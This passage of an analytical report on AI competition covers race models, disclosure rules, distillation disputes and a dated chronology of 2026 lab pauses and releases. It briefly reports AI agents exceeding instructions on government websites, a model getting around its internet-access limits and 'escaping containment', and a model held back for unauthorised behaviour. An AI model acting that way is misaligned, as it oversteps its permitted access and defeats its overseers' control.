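Now suppose both states learn each other's capability. If the rival's is 0.3, the leader can be fully safe and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to zero. If the rival's is 0.8, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is 0.2, which is its margin of 0.1 divided by enmity, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. If the rival's is 0.6, disclosure makes no difference. Whether a disclosure rule helps therefore depends on how often rivals are close in capability.

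Luck makes close races less dangerous, because competitors gain less by cutting corners. If two equally capable states know that they are equal, the model implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. The next table applies this formula to an enmity of 0.5.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Chance of disaster when the states know they are equal |
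|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 80% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case in which public capabilities are safer than private ones until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. A team could estimate decisiveness from past contests by checking how often the competitor slightly ahead a year before the end went on to win.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, both states take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better, because several companies run powerful systems at the same time and any of them could have an accident.

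Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. Sputnik showed the United States that a race it had not treated as urgent was close, and President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite project a priority again. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six bombs by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test the model, because the researchers chose them knowing how each had ended. The missile gap also shows why openness can be hard to achieve in practice. Soviet openness would have calmed the United States, but the Soviet Union was the weaker side and had good reason to hide its weakness.

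### When measurement feeds the race

If a research team publishes its measurement of a lead, it also tells the competitors how large the lead is. If the lead is narrow, this news may persuade both sides to drop their remaining precautions.

Some evidence suggests that developers respond to public comparisons. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied rankings on LM Arena, a site where people compare two AI models' answers and vote between them. They found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors. The rankings may have steered developers' effort, but catching up is also usually easier than extending a lead, and a developer that did badly in a category partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time anyway.

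The safest course is to publish only what a decision requires, which may be no more than industry-wide totals. If the size of the lead matters, the team can give that figure to an inspector or regulator in confidence. But the figure may not stay secret. American estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, yet both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration used the estimates' conclusions in public.

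Delaying publication is more reliable. If a lead typically lasts four to eight months, rivals can learn little about where they stand today from a figure published a year late, though researchers can still use it to study how races work. Rounding is less useful than it seems, because a report that two companies are "within three months" of each other hides the exact gap but still reveals that they are close, which is the dangerous information according to the model.

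The team also needs to set its publication rule before it sees the results. If it publishes large leads and withholds small ones, rivals will learn to take silence as a sign of a close race. A rule that applies whatever the result, such as always waiting a year before publishing, avoids this. With such a rule, outsiders would also know in advance what kind of information to expect, which would help them judge deletions that a company makes for competitive reasons, such as those Anthropic made to METR's report.

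A team can use public figures to test how much its own work would affect the race. It could ask engineers and managers to estimate a rival's position and to say how they would divide the next three months between testing and new features. Half of them, chosen at random, would see a published estimate of the lead before answering the second question. If those who see a narrow lead give less time to testing than the others do, the team has a good reason to keep its own, more accurate figures confidential.

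### How advances travel between AI developers

Competitors learn about each other through the same channels that let them copy each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes research papers, gossip and people changing jobs among these channels. Sometimes an announcement is enough. After OpenAI announced o1, some rivals followed with reasoning models that took several times less computing power to train. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months.

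A team should keep a record of each channel, but the records will be incomplete in different ways.

| Channel | What to record | What the record will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and open models | Date of release, and date of first use by a rival | Methods that developers use without credit |
| Staff moves | Who moved, when, and what they had worked on | What they actually told their new employer |
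| Leaks and gossip | When a rival's plans first mention the idea | Ideas that both companies had independently |
| Espionage | Indictments and security reports | Every theft that nobody caught |
| Distillation | Suspicious accounts and the volume of answers they collected | Use through intermediaries, and how much it helped |

Much of this knowledge moves in both directions. Researchers join the richest laboratories as well as leave them, and the large companies read what smaller ones publish. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A channel narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch doubts that copied ideas alone could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face.

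Espionage probably favours the follower, but there is little to measure. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The number of such cases depends on how hard investigators look as well as how much spying there is. Stolen methods alone would also not be enough for a follower to catch up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to increases in computing power and only a modest share to any one developer's technology, though the analysis leaves out reasoning models.

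### The accusations about distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

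On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models, using resellers to get around regional restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, not a supplement to it.

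The agencies' case is stronger on whether distillation happened than on what it achieved. They say that DeepSeek used certain American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025. Neither could have contributed to R1, which was released in January 2025 and updated that May. They may have contributed to later versions of V3, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong.

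China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry didn't address the claims about resellers and hidden identities. Chinese officials had been less combative in private talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft. They made no firm commitments, according to a US official.

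### How much of the catching-up distillation explains

The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The dispute cannot be settled in these terms, because distillation could be the largest of the five factors and still account for less than half of the progress. It would be more useful to estimate how many months longer the imitation lag would be without distillation.

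Early in 2026 Anthropic published figures for three of the companies, reporting about 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open models, estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's total is 1.5 to 3.75 billion. Lambert considers DeepSeek's use negligible, though Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. The content of the requests also matters more than their number, and some of DeepSeek's had Claude grade answers instead of writing them.

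Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The benefit shrinks as the distilled model gets smaller. R1 solved 79.8 percent of a set of math competition problems. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters solved 72.6 percent, and the smallest distilled model solved 28.9 percent.

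There is also a technical reason to doubt that distillation is the whole explanation. The best models now learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures, and a rival's answers can't replace those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for this later training, which produces the major improvements. On long tasks, a model that has only imitated another tends to make mistakes and fail to recover. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that such a model can still approach its teacher's benchmark scores, and that investors see those scores. Measuring the imitation lag with benchmarks would therefore make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

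The American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's cyber skills were significantly below those of the most recent frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If the agencies are right about the data, distillation didn't close the gap in that skill. However, the skills they say Moonshot was after include software engineering and mathematics, not hacking. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes that distilled models are always inferior, citing the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

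A team could directly estimate the effect of distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, by training two copies of a model with the same computing power and giving only one of them those answers. This would show how much computing power the answers replace, but only for models of a size the team could afford to train. Changes in access offer evidence about full-scale models. Google, for example, stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for fear of distillation. If Chinese models then improved more slowly at reasoning than at skills Gemini still displayed, distillation from Gemini had probably been helping them. If they didn't slow down, their developers may have switched to distilling another company's model.

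A team can measure the accuracy of American beliefs about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as American companies got better at blocking distillation. Officials who agree should write down how far they expect the gap between American and Chinese models to widen, and by when. If companies succeed in blocking distillation and the gap stays the same, those officials have underestimated what Chinese developers can do on their own.

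The surest way to block distillation is for a company to keep its best models to itself or sell them only to selected customers. This would lengthen the imitation lag, but it would also lengthen the detection lag, because rivals and governments would no longer see what the company could do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow detection undermines restraint. A government that encourages companies to withhold their models would therefore need inspectors inside those companies to replace the information that public releases now provide.

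## Recording and dating competitive moves

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause had started in July and ended before the announcement, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company "is pausing" work, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Dating the pause from that report would make it look like a response to Anthropic. To find out who reacts to whom, a team needs to know when each move happened and when rivals could have known about it.

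### What goes in a row

An *event dataset* is a table with one row for each move. The team should write down what counts as a move before collecting data, because once it has seen the dates, it will be tempted to include whichever events fit its explanation.

The dataset should include moves to slow down, such as pauses, postponed training and withheld releases, as well as launches. Otherwise, the team will find evidence only of developers speeding up. Each restart should also have its own row.

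The team should record statements separately from acts. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues a frontier training run. This is an opinion, and the team should record an act only if OpenAI stops a run that lacks the documentation. In his September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. The team should record the call too, since rivals can react to words.

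The next table shows a completed row for OpenAI's second pause. The dates the pause was in effect come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and most of the other details come from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

| Field | What to enter | OpenAI's second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company or government that moved | OpenAI |
| Move and scope | What changed, and how much of the work it covered | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models; ChatGPT ran as normal |
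| Direction | Forward, slower or neither | Slower |
| Decision date | When someone with authority decided | 20 September, inferred from the start of the pause |
| Dates in effect | When the change began and ended | 20 September to 1 October |
| Announcement date | When the actor made it public | 25 September |
| Date of internal use | For a new model, when staff began to use it | Does not apply |
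| Stated reason | The actor's own explanation, with its date | A model had got around limits on its internet access |
| Cost | Time, staff, computing power or revenue given up | 11 days; OpenAI abandoned the training run involved |
| Source | Where each entry comes from | OpenAI; 北京商报 |
| Confidence | How sure the team is of the entries | Medium, because the dates rest on OpenAI's word |

Confidence is high if the actor published the information at the time or an inspector has checked it. It is medium if the date comes only from the actor's later account, or if the team inferred it from other evidence. It is low if the only source is a single second-hand report.

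The record includes a scope entry because companies and reporters use "pause" for very different amounts of work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause only in those activities with its Astra model that did not yet meet new security rules. A machine-written OECD database entry, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), described this as a pause in the model's whole development.

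The two-week pause ended in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then resumed smaller-scale work, restarted a large training run on 28 August, and was still holding back some small experiments on 1 September. Recording the pause only as "two weeks" would understate how long the large run was on hold.

The time and resources a move takes should be recorded in the source's units, because converting them adds guesswork. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing power is still needed after training resumes, so a count of days lost would miss it.

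### Why the announcement date is often the wrong one

If Condon is right that OpenAI's first pause began in July, it began at least 18 days before the company announced it. Anthropic's statement on 14 August that it did not need to pause therefore cannot have caused OpenAI's decision, though it may have affected when or how OpenAI announced the pause. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), correctly put the pause in the past, so a coder who relied on Fortune would have recorded a different order of events from one who relied on Axios.

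Misdating the second pause could lead to a mistake about its cause. Condon reported that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, and decided hours later to halt training. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traced the pause to a separate escape on 20 September, and OpenAI's later account starts the pause on that day. President Trump and President Xi met that week and agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. A pause that began on the 25th could have been a response to their agreement, but Sunday the 20th was too early for that.

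For a new model, the date that matters can be when the developer starts using it internally, which may be weeks before release. OpenAI was already testing Astra internally by 7 August and released it as GPT-6 Astra on about 3 September. Its staff had the model for at least about four weeks before customers did, and may have used it for research in that time.

An announcement can also come before the change it describes. On 30 November Anthropic announced its trial of a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for research, but the wait cannot slow anything until the company finishes training another such model.

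To judge whether Company B reacted to a move by Company A, a team should compare the date B decided to act with the earliest date B could have known of A's move. Using announcement dates for both can make these events appear in the wrong order.

### The moves from July to December 2026

A few of the dates in the chronology need explaining. The page carrying Amodei's first essay gives only the month, so 12 September comes from Berkowitz's report of the labs' endorsements. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* describes GPT-6 Astra as announced "yesterday", which dates the announcement to within a day or so. GPT-6 Cyber's date comes from OpenAI's own list of announcements, *Safety*. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra is the latest possible one, because it is the day Epoch AI reported the model's score.

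*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covered Anthropic's two moves of 30 November.

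| Took effect | Made public | Move | Direction | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, for two weeks | 18 August | OpenAI pauses some frontier training | Slower | OpenAI; Condon | Medium |
| About 7 August | 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Slower | OpenAI | High |
| 28 August | 1 September | OpenAI restarts a large training run | Forward | OpenAI | Medium |
| About 3 September | Same day | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Forward | Stratechery | Medium |
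| 12 September | Same day | Amodei calls for a slowdown and commits Anthropic to outside evaluators | Slower (statement) | Amodei; Berkowitz | High |
| 20 September to 1 October | 25 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Slower | OpenAI | Medium |
| Week to 26 September | Same week | US and China agree to share information on AI dangers | Neither | Condon | High |
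| By 28 September | 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Slower | Beaumont | High |
| By 29 September | 29 September | Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to safety and reliability, and pauses non-essential training | Slower | 北京商报 | Low |
| 29 September | Same day | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Neither | Amodei; Beaumont | High |
| 5 November | Same day | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber | Forward | OpenAI | High |
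| 9 November | Same day | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | Forward | Epoch AI | High |
| By 17 November | By 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Forward | Epoch AI | High |
| November, until at least January | 30 November | Anthropic delays pre-training its next model by at least six weeks | Slower | Amodei; Lotz | Medium |
| After its next frontier model | 30 November | Anthropic adopts a trial 14-day wait before using new models for research | Slower | Lotz | High |

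Eight of the fifteen rows record slowing and five record forward moves. These counts don't show that the industry slowed down on balance, because a two-week pause in some training counts as much as the release of a new flagship model. The team should use the dataset to study the order and timing of moves, and measure pace separately.

### How often releases coincide by chance

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within another eight days. Each of the later two releases could look like a response to the one before it. Before treating them as responses, a team should estimate how often releases would fall this close together if the companies ignored each other.

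If each company releases six models a year at random times, a given rival makes an average of 0.115 releases (6 × 7/365) in any seven days. The chance that it makes none is e^−0.115, or 89 percent, so a release has an 11 percent chance of falling within seven days after one by that rival.

For all six of a company's releases in a year, the chances that none, one or two fall within seven days after one of the rival's are about 50, 37 and 11 percent, which leaves 2 percent for three or more. A team that named the rival in advance and then found three such releases would have some reason to suspect a connection.

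Observers rarely name the rival in advance and instead notice when a release follows one by any major competitor. With four rivals, each release has a 37 percent chance of coming within seven days after one of theirs, and there is a 39 percent chance that at least three of the six releases do. The result also depends heavily on how long a gap the team allows.

| What counts as following | Chance for one release | Chance for three or more of six |
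|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days after one named rival | 11% | 2% |
| Within 14 days after one named rival | 21% | 11% |
| Within 7 days after any of four rivals | 37% | 39% |
| Within 14 days after any of four rivals | 60% | 82% |

Choosing the most suspicious pair of companies after looking at the data causes the same problem. Five companies form 20 possible pairs of a leader and a follower. If each pair has a 2 percent chance of producing three or more close releases by coincidence, and the pairs are treated as independent, the chance that at least one pair does so is about a third. Clustered releases are therefore weak evidence unless the team chose the pair and the number of days before looking.

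A lack of clustering proves little either. If a company timed some releases to answer a rival, so that 30 percent of them fell within seven days instead of 11 percent, it would have only a 26 percent chance of producing three or more within that window in a year with six releases. A one-year study would therefore miss the reaction about three times in four.

Small coding decisions and uncertain dates can also change the answer. If the team counts minor updates and specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, a company might make 12 releases a year, and the chance of following one named rival within seven days rises from 11 to 21 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra counts as following Fable 5.2 within seven days if OpenAI released it on 16 November, but not if OpenAI released it on the 17th.

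Companies don't release models at random times. To allow for this, a team can shift one company's whole calendar by a random number of days, which keeps the gaps between its releases the same, and count the close releases again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how unusual the real number of close releases is. The method doesn't account for common shocks, which need the causal tests described later.

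### Planned events

A company that releases a model within a week of a rival's move must already have had it almost ready, because training takes months. It can, however, change the release date that quickly. The best evidence of a reaction is therefore a change of plan, so the dataset should include the company's last planned release date before the rival's move. Companies could give an auditor their planned dates in confidence every month.

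Some moves also cluster because they were planned in advance. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day OpenAI held its annual developers' conference, AI executives met President Trump and six companies signed the Accord. The conference and the meeting were already scheduled, so their falling on the same day is not evidence that one was a reaction to the other. OpenAI might still have timed its announcement of the delay with them in mind, since a company about to face questions about safety has a reason to announce caution the day before.

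A delay can only be measured against an earlier plan. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) presented Anthropic's announcement for discussion, and one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training some models and moved its computing power to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Amodei says the delay moved the start from November to January. A schedule written before the decision would show whether November had been a firm date, and records of computing use would show what the company used its chips for instead.

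### What the press leaves out

Every company row in the chronology except the Accord concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers were also active during the same five months. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of their own caution, and reporters follow both companies closely. A dataset built from news coverage would therefore make them look unusually active and perhaps unusually careful.

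Companies also influence what reporters cover. OpenAI gave Axios its August news about Astra before other outlets (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A company that wants credit for restraint can arrange coverage of a pause, but it can also let a release slip for a month without telling anyone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber risk, but nobody outside the companies knows how many earlier models they slowed down quietly. Companies are also unlikely to announce that they shortened their safety tests, so this needs to be measured separately.

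To reduce this bias, a team should check the same types of sources for every company each week, including release notes and lists of available models, and record the weeks when it finds nothing. For Chinese companies, the team needs to check Chinese-language sources.

The team can also estimate how many moves it has missed by compiling two lists separately and comparing them. Suppose a search of company websites finds 40 moves, a search of the press finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The press search found half of the moves on the company list. If it found half of all moves, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because reporters often learn of moves from company websites, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would.

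Several articles may come from one source. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* is the same Associated Press story that Condon wrote, so it can't confirm Condon's dates. Copying also spreads mistakes. 北京商报 gave OpenAI's September announcement the title of OpenAI's August post, which could lead a coder to merge the two pauses.

### Leaks

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs. Amodei published the first essay about a day later, and Altman soon supported a slowdown in public. Without the leak, a team would probably have recorded OpenAI as reacting to Anthropic. But Altman had already discussed a pause before the essay appeared, so the essay seems more likely to have affected when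 he spoke publicly than what he thought.

A leak should have its own date in the row, because rivals may have first learned of the move from it, though they may have known earlier through staff who talk to each other. A leak can also determine when a company makes an announcement. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may not have chosen to disclose that decision on the eve of the White House meeting.

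Leaks are selective too, because the people who pass them on have their own reasons for doing so. A remark at a staff meeting may also never become a decision. The team should record the September discussion as a reported statement, leave the meeting date open, and change the entry only if better evidence appears.

### Reasons that change afterwards

OpenAI explained its summer slowdown in three ways within a month. On 7 August it said it had restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. On 18 August it cited the Hugging Face incident, Astra and rapid progress in its research. On 1 September it linked the two-week pause specifically to the incident. All three accounts could be true, since they cover overlapping moves, but a coder who kept only the latest would lose the connection with Astra. Commentators added other explanations. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or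 Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentioned that the labs might have wanted to control their spending before selling shares or might have run out of computing power.

The team should keep every stated reason with its date, even when a newer one appears. It should enter other people's explanations in a separate field, to use when it studies motives.

Hindsight can distort dates in the same way. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company could have noticed those signals, but they aren't evidence that anyone had made a decision, so the recorded decision date should not change.

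The date and cause of Anthropic's delay are also uncertain. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had decided on it "recently" and that no incident had prompted it. But two months earlier 北京商报 had reported that Anthropic was moving engineers and pausing non-essential training to fix problems that incidents in outside tests had revealed. If that report is right, Anthropic began to slow down earlier than Amodei's essay suggests, and at first for a different reason. The two accounts describe different groups of staff, so they may concern separate moves. The team should keep both rows until someone can check the staffing records.

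Web pages change as well. Lotz's article carries two publication times about six hours apart, and editors added information during the day. The final version includes an essay by Altman and Brockman that came out after Amodei's that day. A coder who used the article's first publication time for everything in it could date OpenAI's essay too early. Safety policies also change. In February, for example, Anthropic softened its promise to pause. The team should save a dated copy of every page it uses, including the policies, and record a weakened promise as a move in its own right.

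## Testing whether competitors react to each other

A record of dated moves can show that one company moved after another, but not how strongly either responds to the other. If OpenAI would match half of any slowdown by Anthropic, a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic would slow OpenAI too, but if OpenAI would match none of it, only a rule that binds both companies will slow both. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson devised the standard model of this kind of response while studying the causes of war.

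### Richardson's equations

Richardson described two rival states with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first state's stock of arms, or its military spending, and y is the second state's. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these levels change. The first state arms faster the more its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax slows this growth, because the more a state already has, the more it costs to keep and the less willing the state is to add to it. The constant g covers everything that makes the state arm regardless of what its rival does, which Richardson thought of as grievance. The second state's equation uses l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

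For two AI developers, x and y could be what each spends on computing power for research. A developer's g would then include its desire for the technology itself and customer demand.

The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The two sides settle at these levels only if ab is greater than kl, meaning the brakes are stronger than the reactions. Otherwise each increase provokes a larger one and both levels grow without limit. The table shows what happens when a and b are 1 and g and h are 10.

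| Strength of reaction (k and l) | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | Never settles |

Small errors in measuring the reaction matter most when the reaction is nearly as strong as the brake. If a team measures k and l as 0.9 when they are really 0.95, it will expect each side to settle at 100, but each will settle at 200.

### When one side slows down

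Suppose k and l are 0.5 and both sides are at 20. The first side then decides it wants less, and its g falls from 10 to 5. It settles at 13.3, a drop of 6.7. Its rival drops half as much, by 3.3 to 16.7, although the rival's own wishes haven't changed.

In general, the rival eventually matches a share l/b of the first side's reduction. The share would be nine-tenths with reactions of 0.9 and zero with no reaction. To predict how far OpenAI would match a slowdown by Anthropic, a team has to measure how OpenAI reacts to Anthropic, not how Anthropic reacts to OpenAI. The share can also be negative, meaning that the rival speeds up when the other side slows down.

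Rivals take time to match a reduction. If the equations measure time in years, the rival in this example has matched only 21 percent of the first side's reduction after one year and 33 percent after two. A team that measured too early would therefore underestimate the reaction. For the same reason, a rival would match a smaller share of a temporary pause than of a lasting cut.

Sheikh and Aslam point out in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that the model treats each country as a single actor and all weapons as one kind. It also assumes that each side knows what the other has, although during the missile gap the United States was responding to missiles that did not exist. Finally, it assumes that a state reacts the same way to a rival's cut as to a rival's increase. This last assumption is the riskiest for AI, because most of the available evidence is about companies speeding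 up, while most of the proposed interventions depend on how companies would respond to others slowing down.

### What tests on arms races found

Economists have tried for decades to estimate Richardson's coefficients from military budgets. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) reports that these attempts have generally failed. In its own analysis, Greek and Turkish military spending were linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model predicts. The model fits India and Pakistan better.

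Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, drew two conclusions from this research. The strength of a reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time, and researchers can't study two rivals in isolation from everyone else. In AI, a coefficient estimated while AI was speeding up research only slightly may be wrong once AI does most of the research, and OpenAI has to watch Google and the Chinese developers as well as Anthropic. Dunne and Smith also warn that researchers have concentrated on races in which both sides build up the same weapons, because these are the easiest to estimate. A team that studies only spending on chips could likewise miss a company that responds to a rival by changing its methods.

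Another approach is to test the mechanism that is supposed to drive a race. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter 1974) tested a common account of the Cold War, in which American officials always overestimated Soviet forces and built enough weapons to meet the imagined threat, forcing the Soviet Union to respond. It compared 51 predictions that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and the top of the range was too high in only 9. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range averaged 67 percent of the real number. Many of those missiles were already in place when the secretaries made their predictions, and the growth that followed was about three times what they had predicted.

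These figures show that the United States did not always overestimate, but the evidence is weaker than 51 cases suggests. Two defence secretaries made all the predictions just after the missile gap had embarrassed officials who guessed too high, and most of the predictions were about the same Soviet build-up. The cases also cover only the numbers of missiles and bombers, not their effectiveness, and officials can undercount a rival's weapons while exaggerating what those weapons can do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of the Soviet missile force in the 1970s.

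Wohlstetter also argued that a mistaken fear need not cause a build-up. A state that expects its rival to outspend it may decide that competing is pointless. For example, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara opposed a large missile defence system mainly because he expected the Soviet Union to counter it. American spending on strategic forces fell through most of the 1960s while the Soviet force grew, the opposite of what a strong and quick American reaction would produce. However, the Soviet build-up came a few years after the American one and may have been a slow reaction to it. A test that allowed only a year for a response would have missed such a reaction.

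Critics of American weapons programmes have argued since the early 1960s that other countries would hold back if the United States did. The policy institute NIPP (2021) disputes this, and the disagreement has never been settled. In Richardson's terms, the two sides disagree about the size of l/b.

### Why common shocks look like reaction

The estimates often fail partly because the same events can affect both rivals. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss this identification problem: when two budgets rise together, the data alone may not be enough to tell whether the first side responded to the second, the second to the first, or both to something else.

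For example, suppose two AI developers ignore each other completely. Each one's computing power grows by a different amount every month. Half the variation comes from the supply of new chips, which affects both equally, and half comes from events inside the company. A regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one company's growth from the other's, will give a slope of 0.5. Anyone who reads that slope as a reaction will conclude that each company would match half of a slowdown by the other, when neither would match any of it. If the supply of chips accounted for three-quarters of the variation, the slope would be 0.75.

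Knowing which company moved first doesn't show whether the other was reacting to it. If a chipmaker always supplies one developer two months before the other, the second developer's growth will follow the first's by two months, just as it would if the second were copying the first.

Spending by almost any two AI companies will be highly correlated over the past three years because both have grown, even if neither has reacted to the other. A team should therefore compare changes in spending rather than totals. It should also measure shocks such as chip deliveries and published breakthroughs directly, so that it can subtract their effects.

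### Leaders and followers

In Richardson's equations, a state reacts the same way whether it is ahead or behind. Economists who study patent races, in which the first company to invent something wins the exclusive right to sell it, have found reasons to think that a competitor's reaction depends on whether it is ahead or behind.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added uncertainty about how fast research would go and found that the leader tried harder than the follower, and that both tried harder as the gap closed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached similar results. But Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found that if companies build up knowledge as they go, the one behind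 may work to catch up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower can also catch up if the leader learns of its progress too late to respond.

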